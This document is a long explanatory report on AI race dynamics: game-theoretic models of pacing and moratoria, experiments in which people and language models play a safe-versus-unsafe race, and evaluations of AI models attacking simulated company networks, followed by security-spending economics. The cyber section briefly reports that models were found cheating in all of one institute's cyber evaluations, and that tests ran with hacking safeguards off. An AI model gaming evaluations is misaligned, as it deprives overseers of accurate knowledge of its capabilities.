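AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then the rival can't catch up, even at full speed, so the threat of a race no longer cancels the gain from cheating.

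With the numbers above and a hazard of 3%, pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than about 5.2 years. At a hazard of 2.6%, the limit is about 11 months. Above the upper cutoff of 4%, pacing can last with any lag, and below 2.5% it fails even with the shortest. The limit also shrinks if everything happens faster. If profit growth, discounting and the hazard were all ten times as high, the 5.2-year limit would fall to about six months.

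Hidden progress thus creates the missing case, in which both firms would be better off pacing but neither can trust the other to do so. Revealing internal progress, for example to an evaluator who works inside the company, would shorten the lag. The model leaves out the danger a system can pose while its developer is still using it only internally.

In *Racing to Ruin* (August 2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops development can keep selling what it has but can never resume. The danger ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and further progress eventually becomes too dangerous to be worth it, both eventually stop. If they find out only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind its rival while the danger continues. Each firm then wants the other to stop first, as in the war of attrition, and if the delay is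 long enough, both may race until disaster strikes.

Faster news doesn't always help in that model, because each firm may also doubt whether its rival would ever stop. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival would. The firms can still stop together on an agreed date if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If the news is faster still, one firm can stop first, because a willing rival will follow almost immediately.

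*Racing to the Precipice* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* seem to disagree about transparency because they model different uses of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up, and expecting that response deters them from speeding up themselves.

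### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first posted in December 2025) reached a much bleaker conclusion. In the model, two rivals each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets most or all of the prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer equally.

For example, suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to whichever side deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs $10 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side $500 billion. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

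- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.
- Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.2 × 500 = −100.

Deploying first loses money on average, but waiting loses more because it gives no protection from the rival's disaster. If the disaster were twice as costly, the payoff would be −130 for deploying and −200 for waiting. Deploying would still be better by 70, because the expected cost of the disaster is the same either way.

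In this example, a player prefers deploying first to coming second if the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than $137.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these amounts the suicide region. Doubling the cost of the disaster enlarges the region by raising its upper end to $262.5 billion, but the lower end doesn't change, so nobody deploys any sooner. A costlier disaster does speed up the race if each side believes that its own system is safer. A player that thinks its rival has only a 70% chance of deploying safely would expect to lose $150 billion by waiting, and its incentive to go first grows with the cost of a disaster.

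Tan proposes two ways to close the region. One is to make anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit of twice what a disaster would cost one player, which in this example is $1 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a deposit for a global disaster and sees the rule as a guide for smaller ones. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

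The calculation leaves out the case where neither side deploys, a gap also found in W. G. Nicholson's memorandum on the railway to Seistan. If both wait, there is no disaster and each gets zero, which is better than the −30 from deploying. If a player believes its rival will also wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth −100(1 − *q*), so it should wait if *q* is above 70%. If the disaster is twice as bad, it should wait if *q* is above 35%. Once the rival might wait too, the size of the disaster no longer cancels out, and a larger one makes restraint easier, as in the assurance game.

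Tan answers that the race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration as given. The conclusion follows if a player is certain that its rival will accelerate, but it then depends on that certainty as much as on the shared disaster. An agreement that changed what each side expected of the other could therefore change the result without changing any payoff.

### When a state would pause alone

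In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model of two states in which self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Each state chooses once whether to race or to pause and put safety first. If a state that races builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of disaster. A state that pauses can still build it first, and in that case there is no disaster.

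The results below come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, assuming that the loser gets nothing and the technology is fairly predictable. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a disaster is measured in the same units. In the right-hand column, the lead is large enough that the leader wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | States are level | One state leads |
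|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When the states are evenly matched, one that pauses while the other races still wins 18% of the time, so pausing cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. That small reduction is worth the likely loss of the race only if the disaster would be terrible. A leader that pauses alone still wins 62% of the time and cuts the chance of disaster to about 6%. Pausing is therefore worthwhile for the leader even when the possible disaster is much less severe, but the laggard may take advantage of the leader's caution and race.

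A moratorium also becomes easier if the technology is less predictable, because cutting corners then gives a state a less reliable advantage. With twice the uncertainty, evenly matched states would pause regardless of what their rival did once the harm from a disaster reached 2.2 times the value of winning, down from 8.9 times.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards a moratorium, citing public polls, warnings from researchers and the new national institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows that people have become more worried, but not whether any government thinks a disaster would be twice or nine times as bad as winning would be good.

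### Why the models reach opposite conclusions

A disaster hurts everyone in all of these models, but they differ in whether one side can make it less likely by holding back. Holding back can help in the moratorium model, because a safer competitor may win instead, but not in Tan's comparison, where the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the war. A more destructive war therefore gives that country a stronger reason to wait.

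In all of these models, rivals have less reason to race when the loser gets more. Tan's rivals rush because coming second is worth almost nothing. In the moratorium model, if the loser gets 30% of the value of a safe win, the disaster cost at which evenly matched states will pause whatever the other does falls from 8.9 to 5.9. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have even less to fear from losing the lead, because the firm that is behind keeps earning and can catch up if the leader slows. That seems closer to the market for today's AI models than a prize that only one developer can ever win, although it may poorly describe a contest for military supremacy.

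A pause is less risky for the side that tries it if rivals can see it and that side can reverse it. If the rival doesn't follow, the firm can start again, though it will have fallen somewhat behind. Tan's players can't do this because deployment ends the game, and the two states choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* is an intermediate case, in which firms can watch each other but can't restart. These differences matter in practice because a company can postpone a release and change its mind a month later, but it may not be able to rehire a research team it has dismissed or buy back a site it has sold.

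A lead can make a developer more or less cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the best-placed team takes fewer risks the further ahead it is, and in the moratorium model, a leader can pause and still expect to win. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower races while the leader holds back, so a leader that pauses eventually loses its lead. Whether a leading developer can slow down and still expect to win depends on how much of its lead would remain, which can't be judged from the size of the lead alone.

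The models show what would have to be true for restraint to last, and they refute the claim that self-interest always rules it out, but they don't show which conditions hold. The 15% risk in the moratorium model is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and Tan marks the present race as a dot inside the suicide region without estimating the prize or how bad a disaster would be. Nobody has measured the hazard in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* either, and raising it from 2% to 5% turns a race that suits both firms into one that neither would continue.

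## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

In several of the models above, rivals slow down once the danger is great enough. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people do the same in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They invented a race with set payoffs, recruited 338 people from an online recruitment site to play it, and changed only the danger.

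### The rules and the payoffs

Each participant ran an imaginary company that raced against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

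Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds that player had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The table shows what a player can expect to earn over nine rounds if neither player ever changes course.

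| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 90%, a lone Unsafe player collects 121.6 points but keeps them only one time in ten. At 10%, Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. The race is an assurance game at both 60% and 90%, but a player needs much more trust in the rival at 60%. At that level, a player should choose Safe only if the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 68%, while at 90% a chance of 3% is enough.

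Participants also saw their rival's last move and position, so they could react to each other. This makes always playing Safe a mistake. A rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 10% over nine rounds even in the most dangerous version. That is worth about 99 points to the rival, compared with 59 for a tie. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, the only stable one at the 90% risk level is to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a copier stays half a step behind and never faces the setback, so it earns 16.6 points, while a player who also always chose Unsafe would earn 6.8.

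### What the participants did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play Safe more often when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about equally often, 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers also tested, as planned, whether people who had accepted riskier gambles beforehand would play Unsafe more often, and found no link. Players who worked out the payoffs should have responded strongly to the higher risk, so most participants probably based their choices on something else.

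The other findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after seeing the data, which makes them more likely to be flukes. One is that the 10% group, added after the first results were in, played Unsafe more often (64% of the time). South Africans made up 69% of this group but only 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in play is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

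The link with the rival's behaviour is stronger. For a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. But in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the link may therefore come from pairs who settled into Unsafe play early and responded little to each other's latest move.

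The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is even weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But this result is significant only if the regression also includes the player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.11 without it). In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the effect of position is hard to separate from a habit of playing Unsafe.

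Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much Unsafe play the competition caused. People might have chosen Unsafe nearly as often without a rival, because it paid more each round. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the disasters in the previous section's models harmed everyone.

### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race, each against itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe, with 20 players for each model at each risk level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

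| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its choices were much closer to the worked payoffs than the human participants' were.

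Of the models in the table, GPT-5.4-nano looks the most human, but only on average. When Pham and colleagues used the state of the race to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also differed far more from one another. Grouping all players' first five rounds by similarity produced eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

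A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested comprehension separately, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17%. Under one set of rules, its rate of Unsafe play also ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the game. Some of the seven models are much stronger and may well have understood the race, but this test can't show whether they did.

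The researchers also ran races between copies of a model. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Danger therefore did not rise steadily with the number of teams, whereas it usually does in the theoretical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these races are a poor test of that theoretical model.

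The description of the company's executive had a much larger effect. Changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the results depend so heavily on the prompt, we can learn little from them about real companies, whose attitudes to risk come from their owners, finances and staff.

### Spending more than the prize justifies

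Neither of those experiments let players choose how much to spend. Economists have studied that choice for decades in games with small cash prizes, and *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews the field. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compares 30 studies of Tullock's contest with the theoretical prediction. Players spent significantly more than predicted in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72%.

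In the earlier example of two companies competing for $100 billion, an excess of that size would cut each company's expected profit from $25 billion to $7 billion.

The excess tends to grow with the number of players. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The nine players together spent almost three times the value of the prize.

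Players overspend partly by mistake. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which theory predicts spending of 22.5 each. Players with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, while players with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. A confused player who picks a number at random will pick a higher one on average if the budget is larger, although people may also spend more freely when they have more. Some players also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of players still paid for a chance to win it, and they tended to be the people who had spent most on the real prize.

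But players do not overspend in every type of contest. In rank-order tournaments, where effort and luck together decide who performs best, players' average effort is close to what theory predicts. The 72% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how much AI companies overspend, even if their race is a kind of contest. It is still evidence against assuming that competitors will spend only the amount that maximises their expected profit.

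### Arms races in the laboratory

People will also pay for weapons that, in theory, they should never buy. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired 228 students for a game in which each could buy one "rocket" per round for an Australian dollar, up to twelve in all. A player with more rockets could pay AU$1.50 to wipe out the other player's past earnings and nearly all of their future ones. The attacker gained nothing, so players who cared only about money, and knew their rivals did too, would neither buy rockets nor attack.

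| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | AU$2.43 |
| One starts ahead, but the two can trade | 7 of 26 | AU$3.27 |

When rockets were visible, 12 of the 29 pairs bought one every round, stayed exactly level and never fought. They could have had the same peace without buying any rockets. Most of the other pairs fought, usually as soon as one player fell behind.

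Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes, because nobody could be sure of being ahead, but it did not reduce spending. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In their model, seeing a rival's progress lets a firm respond if the rival breaks a truce, while in the rocket game it mainly showed players when an attack would succeed. Whether openness calms a race may therefore depend on whether the leading side can eliminate the other.

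Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested whether talking helps players avoid an arms race, using a version of Baliga and Sjöström's model in which a few aggressive players can frighten everyone else into arming. Players met once, anonymously, and knew their own type but not their rival's. If the rival did not arm, a player of the most common type earned £7 by not arming and £5.50 by arming. If the rival armed, the player earned £1.50 by not arming and £3 by arming. Such a player should stay unarmed only if the rival is more likely than not to stay unarmed too.

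Theory predicts that every player in this game will arm if they cannot communicate, but only 26 of 40 did. When another 40 players could first exchange free-form, non-binding messages, only 3 armed. For nine in ten players this was an assurance game, meaning that they did better by holding back if their rival did too, though for some the advantage was slight. A friendly message therefore gave most players some hope that their rival would hold back, and so a reason to do the same.

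*The Costs of Conflict* reports a laboratory experiment in which cooperation was nearly a third higher when the damage from a conflict grew with spending on arms than when it did not. This result fits the models in which a worse disaster makes restraint easier, whereas the comparison of 60% and 90% risk in the AI race did not.

### From two-pound prizes to boards and governments

Abbink, in a survey of conflict experiments, points out that researchers in a laboratory can change one factor and hold the rest constant, but that their findings may apply less well outside it because the setting is artificial. Khan's experiment is good evidence that talking caused players to hold back, since the game was otherwise the same. But the players were students with a few pounds at stake, so the size of the drop, from 26 to 3, is weak evidence of how much a meeting between two governments would achieve.

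Participants in the AI race had two minutes for each decision. A company's board can take months and pay for advice, so it should make fewer of the errors that explain part of the overspending in contests. Larger sums may do less to reduce the desire to win, which could well be stronger in people who have built their careers on being first.

Anonymity probably makes restraint look harder than it is for real organisations. The players could not sign a contract, inspect each other's work or carry a reputation into the next game, while companies and governments can do all of these to some extent. But the players also risked much less by trusting a rival. A student who held back while the rival armed earned £5.50 less than if both had held back, whereas a company could lose its business and a state could lose its security.

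## Measurements of AI in cyberattack and defence

Attackers and defenders can both use AI models to look for flaws in software. Developers charge for these models by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, so either side can search more by spending more. Researchers can measure this race fairly directly by giving a model a simulated company network and a fixed number of tokens and recording how far it gets.

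### The claim that defenders must outspend attackers

In April 2026, the technology writer Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that a defender must spend more tokens finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. Bitcoin uses proof of work to choose which computer adds the next batch of transactions to its records. The computers make guesses, and the one that makes the most is the most likely to win. Breunig thought security had become similar: "You win by paying more." The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to mean that companies have a strong incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews.

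Breunig's evidence was a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had developed and released only to selected organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps per run. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

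Breunig estimated that each run cost $12,500, so the ten runs cost $125,000, or about $42,000 per success. An attacker who expected to gain $100,000 from such a network would make a profit. Breunig concluded that even if tokens become cheaper, defenders' costs will depend on the market value of an exploit (a working way to use a flaw).

The test is weak evidence for that conclusion because it measured only attacks. The institute had planted a route through the network for the model to find, and nobody was defending the network. The results indicate the cost of getting through a weakly protected network, but not how much searching a defender would have to do beforehand to keep the model out.

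Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, objected to the comparison with Bitcoin. In Bitcoin's proof of work, enough guessing always finds an answer. But a program can behave in only so many ways, and a model can generate only so many useful ideas about it, so after enough runs nothing new turns up. From then on, the limit is the model's intelligence. His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that arises only when several mistakes combine. The weaker models he tried flagged code that looked suspicious but did not work out why the mistakes mattered together. He expects the side with better models, and faster access to them, to beat the side with more computing power.

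The AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they have larger token budgets. Results also depend on the model, since Mythos Preview got six steps further on average than Opus 4.6 with the same 100 million tokens.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

Models improved quickly over the rest of the year. The table shows how many runs succeeded on three of the institute's simulated networks.

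| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

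In the May results, described in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a model completed Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial equipment, for the first time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so Anthropic was not the only company making progress.

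Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The institute spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models also did original security research, testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its simulated networks before.

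Success on The Last Ones in April cost roughly 250 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in December. That ratio does not measure how fast prices fell, because the networks were different and Breunig estimated the earlier cost from outside the institute. However, the later network was much harder. The results fit Sanfilippo's argument, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time while a better model from the same company succeeded at low cost. The institute says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

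Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions of the December test helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching, so the test could not show whether a model would go unnoticed or keep its access once somebody responded. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began much like an intruder who already has a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

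Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

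According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released without a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage, but it is weaker evidence about later models, which can do things that GPT-5.5 could not.

Defenders that don't improve their security fall behind quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Newer models have beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at the February rate, a company that tested its systems once a year would face models that could complete tasks about six times as long as at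 the previous test.

Safeguards on commercial models may delay attackers, but they do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that these figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

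### How much searching is enough

Suppose a program contains 20 flaws, and each unit of searching finds half of those that remain. The first unit finds 10, the second finds 5, and after five units only about 0.6 of a flaw remains on average. If a unit costs $50,000 and each flaw would cause $100,000 of damage, the fifth unit is worth buying because it prevents about $62,500 of damage. The sixth would prevent only about $31,000, so the company should stop after the fifth.

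The same example can test Breunig's claim. Suppose the defender searches first and fixes everything it finds, and then an attacker, who needs only one flaw, searches just as effectively.

| Defender's units | Attacker's units | Chance the attacker finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 46% |
| 5 | 50 | 47% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.9% |

A defender that outspends its attacker five to one can still be in serious danger if it hasn't searched its code thoroughly. Once nearly all the flaws are gone, it is fairly safe even from an attacker that spends ten times as much, because extra searching finds almost nothing. If the code stays the same, a defender can therefore spend heavily once and then taper off, whatever its attackers do.

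But most programs change, and if new code adds four flaws a month, one unit of searching a month leaves four flaws in the program indefinitely. Reducing that to about 0.6 flaws takes three units every month, or 36 a year, whereas the unchanging program needs five in total. Breunig expects software teams to add a permanent "hardening" stage after writing and reviewing code, in which models search for exploits until the budget runs out. AI tools that write code faster could make that stage larger, unless they also write code with fewer flaws.

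A better model can also restart the search. Suppose a new model recognises ten flaws in the old program that no earlier model could understand. The defender then needs about four more units to get back to where it was, and if it waits, an attacker with the new model may find one of these flaws first. Even with Sanfilippo's limit on what one model can find, spending may therefore continue in bursts after each major release. The defender's best time to search is before attackers get the model.

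### Finding a flaw is only the start

Finding a flaw makes a defender safer only once somebody has fixed it and installed the fix. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used two months later, but the worm still infected hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws known to be under attack. Using more AI tokens would have shortened those delays only if it had helped people to test and install patches.

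Maintainers must also check what the models find. Daniel Stenberg leads the project behind curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices. In autumn 2025, he and his colleagues made about 50 fixes after a researcher sent them a list of problems found with AI tools. But in January 2026 he ended curl's payments for bug reports, after the project received many worthless reports written with AI. Both events came before Mythos Preview. Better models should raise fewer false alarms, but a small team of volunteers can still receive reports of more real bugs than it has time to fix.

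Much of what keeps attackers out is routine security work rather than the search for unknown flaws. After its April test, the AI Security Institute recommended regular updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. A company that neglects these could spend more on tokens than any attacker and still lose its data through an old flaw it never patched.

### The standard model of security spending

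Economists had a model of how much to spend on security long before anyone bought tokens. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb considered a company with a single set of information to protect. Let *L* be the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and let *v* be the chance that an attack would succeed without any extra spending. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending *z* reduces the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each further dollar helps less than the last. The company should choose the *z* that maximises

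[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Suppose a company expects to lose $400,000. Spending $100,000 would halve the risk, and halving it again would take another $200,000. Under one of these families, the company should spend $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. It should accept the remaining $200,000 of expected damage, because reducing it further would cost more than it saved. If AI doubled the expected loss to $800,000, the company should spend about $183,000.

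In the other family, a company's best choice can be to stop spending on information once it becomes very exposed, because protecting it is then too expensive. With Gordon and Loeb's illustrative values, extra spending is worthwhile only if an attack's initial chance of success is between about 10% and 70%.

The 37% limit does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* describes functions that meet the same conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser conditions, the share can approach 100%. For example, if spending $390,000 removes a threat completely and smaller sums do little, it is worth paying the full amount to avoid an expected loss of $400,000. Nobody knows which function describes a real company searching its code with AI.

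Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses, such as an attack on a national power grid. They hold the chance of an attack fixed, so the attacker never responds to what the defender does and the model does not include an arms race.

### When the attacker responds

Ebel (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, adapted a Cold War model of American weapons deployment to add an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. In this model, the defender's best spending is generally well above the level Gordon and Loeb recommend, and it can jump when the system becomes slightly more or less vulnerable.

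Iliaev, Oren and Segev apply Tullock's contest to cyberattack and defence in *A Tullock-contest-based approach for cyber security investments*. Suppose, in a simple version of this contest, that a break-in would cost a company $1 million but bring the attacker only $100,000, and that the attacker's chance of success equals its share of the two sides' combined spending. The table shows what each side would spend if AI made every dollar ten times as effective for one side or both.

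| Who has the better tools | Company spends | Attacker spends | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $83,000 | $8,300 | 9% |
| Both sides | $83,000 | $8,300 | 9% |
| Only the attacker | $250,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Only the company | $9,800 | $980 | 1% |

If both sides improve equally, they do ten times as much searching for the same money and neither gains an advantage. If only the attacker improves, the company triples its spending and still suffers many more break-ins. This is why Sanfilippo's point about faster access matters so much, and why giving defenders a new model a few months early could help.

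Protection can save the company less even when the company spends more on it. With no protection, the company would lose the full $1 million. When neither side has AI, its expected damage and security spending total about $174,000, so protection saves it about $826,000. When only the attacker has AI, the total is $750,000, so protection saves only $250,000. If the attacker's tools were a hundred times as effective, the company would cut its security spending to $83,000 and suffer a break-in 91% of the time.

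One company's security spending also affects other companies. In a model by Hausken (2006), the attacker divides its effort between companies according to how valuable and how well protected they are. A company's defences can then divert attacks to others, which gives each company a reason to spend more than would be best for all of them together. Open-source software has the opposite effect. Breunig points out that a company that pays to check a widely used library protects everyone else who uses it. Each user may therefore wait for another to pay, although a popular library is also worth more to attackers.

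### What defenders have spent

If defenders had to keep raising their spending to stay safe, their budgets should be growing. The best evidence is a yearly survey by IANS Research and Artico Search, which drew responses from more than 500 security executives in 2026. Average budgets grew by 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*. They grew by 5% in 2026, as Hinton (2026) reported in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*. Median growth that year was zero, because 45% of budgets stayed flat and 10% were cut.

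Security spending is shifting towards AI even where total budgets aren't growing. In the 2026 survey, 69% of executives named AI among their priorities for additional security money, more than chose anything else. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* that 91% expected AI to make their teams more productive over the next year. An arms race in which both sides get better tools would produce this pattern, but so would finance departments refusing to pay for more protection. Among executives with shrinking budgets, 78% blamed companywide cost-cutting. Among those with growing budgets, 48% cited greater business or operational risk, and only 3% cited a major breach in their industry.

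A survey of about 300 security leaders by the consultancy BCG put the rise in cyber spending at 12% for 2025, three times the IANS average, and more than 80% of respondents were still increasing their budgets into 2027. Nearly nine in ten companies reported attacks that used AI in the previous year, and 35% suffered significant financial or operational harm from them. The IANS survey is the better guide to a typical company because it has more respondents, repeats its questions each year and reports the median. But both surveys rely on what executives choose to report, and the IANS results came out in September 2026, only five months after Mythos Preview. Many companies set security budgets once a year, so they may not yet have responded to the newest models.

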